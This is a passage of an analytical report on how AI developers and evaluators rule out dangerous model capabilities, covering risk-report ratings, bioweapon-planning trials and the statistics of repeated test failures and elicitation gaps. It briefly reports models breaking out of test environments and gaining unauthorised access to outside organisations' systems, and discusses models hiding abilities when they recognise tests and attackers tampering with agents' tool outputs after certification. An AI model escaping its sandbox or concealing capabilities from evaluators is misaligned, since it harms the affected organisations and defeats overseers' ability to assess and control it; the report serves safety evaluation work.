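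| Cotra, 6 November | Progress as of October | Anthropic's threshold | Already crossed |
| Anthropic, 10 November | Expected progress | Anthropic's threshold | Met |

Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since the policy applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. But the expectation clause was already in force in August. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and its models were improving quickly, so it needed to say whether it expected to pass two soon, which the phrase "not yet" leaves unclear.

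The answer also mattered in practice, because crossing the threshold can trigger the policy's requirement for outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not. METR still conducted its review, by agreement with the company.

Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. A second opinion from people who saw more is worth having, but the public must take much of it on trust.

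### Models that developers could not clear

Developers sometimes decline to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them. It did rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time.

One of its experiments shows how the two cases differed. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Experts at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times that group's score, or 70%.

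| Model | Average score | Range with reported margin | Does the range include 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 50–76% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 31–53% | No |

Opus 4's average fell short of the line, and every plan still contained critical failures. A developer that looked only at the average could have cleared the model. Once the margin of error counts, the experiment can't exclude that Opus 4 reached 70%, but it gives a fairly good reason to think that Sonnet 4 did not. (The margins leave out the uncertainty in the internet-only group's own score.)

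OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology. It called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 the next month. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

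These designations are a sensible response to inconclusive tests, and the developer with 100 failed cyberattacks could make one too. But they give little information about how likely the danger is, because "we cannot rule it out" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance. A precautionary designation also can't turn out to be false the way a rule-out claim can, because the developer never said the model was dangerous.

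Developers also have less reason to keep testing once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's February report still gave Opus 4's results for the weapons-planning experiment and for expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, because Anthropic had not repeated either one on Opus 4.6. Cheaper tests suggested the danger had grown. On one set of virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 against a threshold of 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept the lighter safeguards, scored 0.76 on a related task with the same threshold, so some rule-out claims were close calls.

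After such a designation, safety depends on the safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters arrived with Opus 4 in May 2025 and Anthropic's report covered events up to mid-July 2026, so the gap must have included February 2026. That month, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among the protections behind its "very low but not negligible" rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous users, but the rating depended on a partly wrong assumption about safeguards.

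### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also assesses the risk that its models cause harm through misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies their developers did not intend. In February, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", a higher rating than in February.

METR (2026), an outside group, agreed with the February rating for Opus 4.6, partly because weeks of deployment had passed without a major incident. The lack of a major incident is weaker evidence about sabotage than about automated research, because a model may sabotage its developer's work covertly. The strength of this evidence also depends on how hard people have looked for incidents.

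In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own old test records and found incidents that nobody had reported. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet in or around external test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

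Such incidents and the models' growing abilities probably both contributed to the higher rating. In February, Anthropic based its case partly on Opus 4.6 being too unreliable on complex tasks to undermine the tests of its own behaviour. The August report covered stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believed. Either would weaken the evidence from tests in which a model behaved well.

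The rise in risk from "very low" to "low" could be twofold or a hundredfold, and the claims in the August report contain no percentages. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. It used "unlikely" in some of the supporting claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in others. Weaker claims can reasonably support a stronger one, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason.

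Other fields have tried to give such words fixed meanings, but their definitions differ. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 5 to 20% to American intelligence analysts and 0 to 10% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Neither scale includes "somewhat unlikely". A reader who applied the intelligence scale to Anthropic's claim would conclude that the chance of severe hidden misalignment was at least 1 in 20, presumably far more than Anthropic meant.

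"Low" is also ambiguous because Anthropic applies it to expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. One reader might call that risk low because the deaths will almost certainly never happen, while another might call it intolerable.

The reviewers of these ratings also differed in how much they could verify. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could mostly check its reasoning. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. The METR team that studied research speed-ups also had unpublished benchmark scores, training data and interviews with staff, so it could check some of Anthropic's evidence.

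### An earlier complaint about evaluation reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, anticipated several of these problems in June 2025. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results implied safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of its reported biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

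Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were eliciting too little of their models' ability, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much they were missing.

Later reports addressed the first complaint best. Anthropic now breaks its case into separate claims and gives reasons for each, so METR could accept some and dispute others. OpenAI's biology designations mostly ended the awkward pairing of expert-level scores with a verdict of "not yet dangerous".

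Anthropic has also become somewhat clearer about which tests matter. In February, it reported that every model it tested, including those with lighter safeguards, beat human experts on a virology quiz, and said it included the scores only to track the trend. But it has not really said what result would change its mind. On the second research suite, Opus 4.6 exceeded the score Anthropic had set in advance, and Anthropic still ruled out the capability based on the survey. It may have been right to trust its staff over an automated test. But if a developer can replace a failed test with more favourable evidence, setting a score in advance does little to constrain it.

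The complaint about elicitation remains mostly unanswered. Anthropic asked its employees to imagine what three months of better scaffolding and tools would add, and METR was especially sceptical that people could judge this for a model they had barely used. Anthropic would have had to build the better scaffolding and rerun the tests to find out.

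## How much do repeated failures in testing prove?

A developer whose model still fails with the best scaffold it can build has to decide how many failures are enough. The 100 failed cyberattacks in our example are good evidence that the model rarely succeeds, but much weaker evidence that an attacker who kept trying would fail too.

### What 100 failures rule out

Let p be the model's chance of success on one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The model fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all 100 attempts with probability (1 − p)^100. If p were 10%, the model would fail all 100 about once in 38,000 test runs, but if p were 1%, it would do so 37% of the time. Testers who see 100 failures can therefore dismiss a p of 10% but not 1%.

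The usual cut-off is the success rate p at which 100 straight failures would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^100 equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, at 95% confidence. After n failures the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for all but the smallest tests. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur credits its formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and 100 failures then rule out only rates above about 4.5%.

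Real tests of this kind can be much smaller. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports results from ten attempts at each of two practice networks. Ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%, and a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. In 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the second network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If another model had failed all ten, the gap might be luck, because three successes distributed at random among the two models' 20 attempts would all go to Mythos 11% of the time.

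### How many tries does the attacker get?

A limit of 2.95% per attempt means little until we know how many attempts the attacker can make. If each attempt has a chance p of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − (1 − p)^1000 chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance to 5%, p must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/1000), or about 0.005%. Testers would need 58,404 failures in a row to rule out a higher p at a 95% confidence level.

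| Attacker's attempts | Highest rate per attempt that keeps the overall chance to 5% | Failures needed in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 58,404 |

To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker might make, so 100 failures are too few for even two attempts. With 100 failures and no other evidence, testers can't rule out a 26% chance that an attacker succeeds within ten attempts, or a 95% chance within 100.

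This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise success. That is easy with a stolen file, but someone who collected 1,000 recipes for a toxin would have to find out which one worked. An attacker may also get only a few attempts at a real network before defenders respond. But the 1,000 attempts could come from 1,000 users who each try once, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, because p rises with each attempt.

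Real models do give some harmful answers at very low rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one answer per request would therefore have missed most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. The experiment measured whether models would answer harmful requests, not whether they could carry out an attack.

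### Setting the limit in advance

It is safer to set a limit on the tolerable success rate before testing, because otherwise a developer can pick whichever limit its results meet. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat ruling out a capability as a one-sided test. Testers first assume that the model's success rate is at or above the limit, and they reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be surprising if the true rate were at the limit. The test is one-sided because the only concern is that the rate is too high.

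With a 5% limit on the success rate and a 5% chance of error, 59 straight failures are enough to clear a model, but 58 are not. A model whose true success rate is 1%, well below the limit, would still succeed at least once in 59 attempts 45% of the time, and so would not be cleared. The test's power, its chance of clearing such a model, is therefore only 55%. Testers can raise it by running more attempts and allowing a few successes. Every design below would clear a model with a 5% success rate no more than 5% of the time.

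| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

A developer that uses the last design can say that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time even after seeing it complete the attack four times, but can't say that the model lacks the ability.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

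### Stopping early

Testers must also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose they plan 59 attempts, see one success, and run 34 more in the hope of meeting the 93-attempt standard, which allows one success. Each standard alone has a 5% error rate, but a model with a 5% success rate now has two chances to pass and will pass 7.5% of the time.

A sequential test lets testers check the results after every attempt without this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes a version in which testers choose an acceptable success rate as well as the limit, then keep a running score. With an acceptable rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, each failure adds 0.041 to the score and each success subtracts 1.61. The testers clear the model when the score reaches 3. A model that never succeeds reaches that score after 73 attempts, and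 a single success cancels about 39 failures.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. This is plausible given a classical formula, used by Singh, for the lowest average number of attempts that any procedure with given error rates can achieve. For a model with a 1% success rate, that minimum is about 110 attempts, compared with 181 for the fixed test in the last row of the table.

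The number of clean attempts needed depends heavily on the acceptable rate. The testers in this example would need 60 if they chose 0.1% and 116 if they chose 2.5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which examines sequential tests for driver-assistance systems, criticises one earlier way of choosing the acceptable rate as arbitrary, given how strongly it affects the amount of testing.

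### Testing many abilities

Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities at once. If a model has ten of them, each with a success rate right at the limit, and each test has a 5% error rate, there is a 40% chance that developers will wrongly rule out at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. With a limit of 5%, each test then needs 104 failures rather than 59. The correction adds fairly few attempts per test, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities.

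Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use the Simes correction, which ranks the results by strength and applies the full Bonferroni threshold only to the strongest. By itself, the Simes test supports only the weaker conclusion that at least one of the abilities is below the limit.

A correction for testing several abilities should count every ability tested, including those that appeared. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose a model has ten abilities, each with a true success rate of 3%, and testers try each one 100 times. There is a 31% chance that exactly one never appears. If the testers counted only that ability, they would make no correction and report an upper limit of 2.95%, which is below the true rate. Their error rate would be at least 31%, not the intended 5%, because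 they chose which ability to report after seeing the results. The paper's simple correction counts all ten abilities and gives a limit of about 5.3%.

The developer doesn't need to correct for running ten tests if it clears the model only when the model passes all of them. To be cleared, a model with even one of the abilities at the limit would have to pass the test for that ability, which it will do at most 5% of the time. The correction matters when people will rely on the ten claims separately.

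### A rate or half that rate

Kaur instead measures how far a null result should shift someone's belief from a given rate toward half that rate. Halving the rate is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

In our example, a model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 attempts 4.8% of the time, and one with a 1.5% rate would do so 22% of the time. The result is therefore about 4.6 times as likely from the weaker model. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now be 82% sure of the lower one, although the same 100 failures rule out a 3% rate at a 95% confidence level. The two figures differ because the fixed-limit test depends only on how rarely a 3% model would fail 100 times in a row, while Kaur's comparison also depends on how often a 1.5% model would, and a 1.5% model would usually succeed at least once too.

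The comparison therefore takes more trials. These are the numbers of clean trials needed at three rates:

| Goal | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out the rate at a 95% confidence level | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold towards half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Showing that a new model's rate is half an older model's is even harder, because testers have to estimate both rates. Kaur calculates that if the older model's rate is 1%, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

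AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers but much too small to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. On StrongREJECT, the set of 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used, it is 73%. A run on AdvBench with no harmful answers should raise the odds that a model's rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

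Kaur also argues, correctly, that at higher rates a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Both results favor the model with the lower rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, testers should expect about five harmful answers on AdvBench from the worse model and two or three from the better one, so seeing just one is also evidence for the better model.

### What counts as one attempt?

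All these numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the testers in our example wrote ten attack plans and had the model try each one ten times, because a bad plan would make all ten attempts with it fail.

Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 attempts count as about 53 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 2.95% to about 5.5%. Kaur warns that this method is rough and recommends modelling the groups directly. A standard model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 4.2% for the same numbers. If attempts at the same plan always had the same result, the 100 attempts would count as only ten, and the limit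 would be 26%.

They can't learn ρ from the 100 failures, because with no successes they can't tell whether successes would have come in clusters. They have to estimate it from something else, such as how often attempts at the same plan got into the first machine.

What counts as one attempt depends on the kind of testing. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt. For a second, someone has to start again from scratch, preferably someone else. One expert attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of automated prompts. If an expert exposes a capable model nine times in ten and wrongly flags a harmless one once in ten, a single failed attempt lowers the odds of danger ninefold. If automated prompts flag a capable model 0.1% of the time and a harmless one 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean results to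 lower the odds as much. The expert's advantage depends on how often the expert misses a capable model or wrongly flags a harmless one, and few developers measure these rates.

Reports can also mix up counts of prompts and counts of responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's description of a test of Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged harmful. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful. We can't tell from the published count how often a user would receive one.

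### One network or many

Our developer tested one practice network, but its claim covers company networks in general. Suppose it had picked that network at random from all those an attacker might target. After 100 failures there, the model might still succeed every time on up to 95% of the others, because the testers could have picked one of the 5% it can't break. With ten attempts on each of ten random networks, the average success rate across all networks could still be as high as 26%. The limit on that average falls to 2.95% only if each of the 100 attempts uses a different random network. An attacker can also look for the easiest target, and none of these designs puts a useful limit on the model's success rate there.

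*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that testing more networks can't replace making more attempts per network either. Suppose a model tries to break into each of many networks once and succeeds on 5% of them. It might always succeed on 5% of networks and never on the rest, or it might have a 5% chance on every network. If it gets 100 attempts at each, it will break into 5% of them in the first case and 99% in the second. Testing a million more networks once each wouldn't reveal which case is true.

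More attempts per task narrow the range of possibilities, but often not by enough. Singh and Singh used public results with 10,000 attempts per maths or coding problem to calculate what testers could have learned from only 16 attempts per problem, even with unlimited problems. Based on 16 attempts, the highest possible share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. Testers can narrow this range by making an assumption about how difficulty varies between problems, but on one set of school maths problems a standard assumption understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

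*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when results from some tasks support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In the worst case, if the settings have nothing in common, ten of them take about ten times as much testing as one. If they overlap, testers can reuse results and need far fewer tests. For claims about every single case, such as "it always adds correctly", finite testing can fail altogether, because all the errors may lie in a small set of cases that nobody tried. Likewise, a model could fail every test yet succeed in a few untested cases.

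### Attackers who wait

Even a large and varied test covers only behaviour up to the day it ends. Inderjeet Singh analyses an attacker who can tamper with what an AI agent sees, such as the replies from its tools, but waits until an evaluator has certified the agent. Up to that point, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched agent would do, so no statistical test can detect the attacker.

Singh calculates the minimum number of extra failures such an attacker can cause on average if nobody checks the agent after certification. This is the number of later uses, times how much the attack raises the failure rate, times the evaluator's chance of certifying an untouched agent. With 1,000 uses, a failure rate that rises from 1% to 90%, and a 95% chance of certification, that is about 846 extra failures. The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula, so longer testing doesn't help unless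 it also makes the evaluator less likely to certify untouched agents.

In an experiment with simulated banking tasks, attacks that began after certification caused about two extra security violations for every four tasks. Continued monitoring, with the option of withdrawing certification, reduced violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 tasks, but the agent also did less work.

### Estimating rates too low to test directly

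Few developers would run 58,000 attempts at a long cyberattack. One alternative is to test the attack in stages, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) does for the risk of AI agents completing long tasks. Testers start the model at successive points in the attack, measure its chance of getting from each point to the next, and multiply those chances together. If our model failed all 100 attempts at each of three stages, the testers could put an upper limit of about 0.0065% on the success rate of the whole attack, even after correcting for three tests. With 300 failures at the complete attack instead, the limit would be 1%.

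Such a large gain depends on the strong assumptions that the model can't skip a stage and that the prepared starting points resemble those it would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* does not test the second assumption. According to the paper, the method can also fail if the agent improves between attempts or if the attempts share a hidden cause.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the tested prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer. A prompt that fails once still has some probability of producing a harmful answer on another try. They measured this probability for a few hundred prompts, rescaled the ten highest values, fitted a line to them, and extended it to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse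 forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of forecasts of the worst prompt, about a third were too low. The method also fits a line to only ten points and assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. But the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version rarely produces the failures that matter, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate may be useless.

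*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model behaves in extreme ways, using only its answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, varies them, and repeats, while tracking how rare each step is. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

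Importance sampling suits harmful answers that a model could give but usually doesn't. Making a model more likely to attempt a network attack doesn't give it the skill to carry one out. If the unsafe version of our model also failed every attempt, the method would return an estimate of zero, and the testers would have to rely on the rule of three again.

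## How often does testing miss an ability that is there?

The limits calculated from 100 failures apply only to the model as its testers set it up. If that setup is too weak for the task, more attempts won't reveal the ability. The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Testers who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens could have seen a capable model fail 10,000 times. They would have calculated an upper limit of 0.03% on its success rate, which would be correct for attempts of that length but would not apply to an attacker who pays for 30 million tokens.

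A rule-out claim therefore depends on the miss rate of the whole procedure, including its prompts, tools, budget, training, number of attempts and scoring. Extra attempts reduce only part of that miss rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a team's scaffold is so poor that a capable model never succeeds with it, and that with a good scaffold a capable model succeeds in 5% of attempts. After n attempts the miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^n, which is 42% after 20 attempts, 10.5% after 100 and 10% after a million.

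Some failures have nothing to do with ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from automated tests and found refusals and faults in tool use. If the model in our example refused to attack in 30 of its 100 attempts, and its command line broke in another 10, only the other 60 failures are evidence of what the model can do.

### What a null result does to the odds

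Let c be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability. Let m be the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the ability after a null result:

cm / [cm + (1 − c)(1 − f)]

Suppose c is 20%, m is 20% and there are no false alarms. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability. Of those, 4 would pass the test, along with all 80 of the others, so 4 of the 84 models that passed, or about 4.8%, would have the ability. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a model has the ability from one in five to one in 21, which is still too high to justify saying that it "cannot" do the dangerous thing.

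| Miss rate | Chance after a null result, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

A modest false-alarm rate makes little difference. A rate of 10% raises the 4.8% to 5.3%. But a high rate can make a null result worthless because, as Kaur shows, the result is informative only if the procedure separates capable models from incapable ones. If a procedure reports the ability in 90% of both kinds, a null result is equally likely for either and doesn't change the odds. If it reports the ability in 90% of capable models and 85% of incapable ones, five independent null results lower the odds of danger by a factor of 7.6, which is less than the ninefold drop from one failed attempt by a good expert.

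Those five results have to be independent. If chance causes the misses, running a procedure with a 20% miss rate twice brings the combined rate down to 4%. If a weak scaffold causes them, the second run will miss the same models and the rate will stay at 20%.

### Positive controls

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to run the procedure on positive controls, which are models known to have the ability, and count how many it detects. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. A single control would have shown the problem with a 10-million-token limit on The Last Ones, because a test with that limit would have missed a model that AISI knew could complete the task.

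Testers need many controls to establish a low miss rate. If they try ten and detect all ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26% at a 95% confidence level, by the same calculation as for ten failed attempts. If they miss one, the upper limit rises to 39%.

| Upper limit wanted on the miss rate | Controls needed, all detected |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For the developer who started at 20%, a miss rate of 26% would leave a 6.1% chance of danger instead of 4.8%, so having only ten controls makes only a limited difference. It matters much more when the harm is so severe that the miss rate must be no higher than 1%. Showing that for biological weapons would take 299 independent models that could help build one, and nobody has that many. Ten versions of one model don't count as ten controls, because they tend to succeed and fail together.

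The available controls are also likely to be too easy. Testers know a model has an ability because somebody has already drawn it out, so models whose abilities are hardest to draw out never become controls. Before any model has crossed a threshold, there may be no natural controls. A developer could train a weaker model in the relevant skill, but that model might show the skill more readily than one that picked it up in general training.

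Even a good control may not resemble the model under test. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a procedure that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's. It may also fail if the new model hides its ability when it recognises a test.

### Comparing independent teams

A developer without controls can have two teams test the same models separately and then compare their findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by checking how many animals from a first catch turn up in a second.

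Suppose the first team finds the ability in eight models and the second in nine, and six models are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's nine, so its miss rate is about 33%. The second found six of the first team's eight, so its miss rate is 25%. Together they found 11 models, and the overlap suggests that there are about 12 capable models, so both teams probably missed one.

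This works only if the teams miss different things. If another five models had the ability but needed a technique that neither team knew, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 33%. But the first team would have missed nine of 17 capable models, or 53%. Teams that read the same papers and download the same scaffold can easily miss the same things.

Outside teams also know less about the model than its developer does. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's tests of GPT-5, and that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities were not misleading. Such exchanges probably improve the outside test, but they also make the two organisations' conclusions less independent.

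### Scores that rise with effort

Testers can also vary how hard they try and plot the score against the effort. If the score is still rising when they stop, they know it understates what the model can do.

AISI varied the token budget on its suite of short hacking tasks. It measured each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, testers who kept to 2.5 million tokens would first see a 14-hour horizon about 13 months after models could reach it with 50 million.

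McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. These are the average gains:

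| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
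| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the original tests already allowed large token budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but published tests often allow more than 1 million already. The elicitation gap, the difference between what a test measures and what better elicitation would reveal, depends a lot on how small the original test's budget was.

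These figures don't measure how often tests miss a dangerous ability. A miss occurs only if the gap hides the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. A 12-point gap would hide this if the model were just above the threshold, but would make no difference if it were far below.

For the riskier abilities, most of the curves had not levelled off. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. The newest, which already completed most of the steps, had also levelled off.

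A flat curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. HealthBench scores barely rose with more tokens, but letting models revise their answers still added about 14 points. On The Last Ones, testers who counted only complete attacks and stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen a flat line at zero. Counting partial progress helps, which is one reason AISI scores that network by how many of its 32 steps a model completes.

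Feedback can matter as much as budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. An attacker on a network usually gets this feedback, because they can see whether an exploit gave them access to the machine. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin gets much less feedback.

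### Testing old models again

A fourth way to estimate the miss rate is to use newer methods to retest models that passed an earlier test. If 50 models passed and the newer methods find the ability in five of them, the earlier test missed at least five capable models. To calculate the miss rate, testers also need to know how many capable models the earlier test caught. If it caught 15, it missed at least 5 out of 20, or 25%.

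In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI describes how it and Irregular, an AI security company, retested older models alongside newer ones. Each used a selection of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that models succeeded more often with larger budgets, and that models from November 2025 onwards gained the most. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a 10-million-token limit would have missed at least that share of the tasks that some model could solve.

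The same work shows that a miss rate estimated from old models can be badly wrong for newer ones. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. A tester who estimated the miss rate from those models would have concluded that small budgets were enough, but they were too small for the next generation.

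Older estimates of the gap are best treated as evidence about the models of their time. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows dates from before 2025, and METR found in 2024 that, on some agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version (cited in *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026).

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research that found gains from elicitation equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. If gaps of that size persist, they exceed the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered a full assessment under Anthropic's policy until 2026. A developer could then miss more ability through weak elicitation than the next model it had to test would add.

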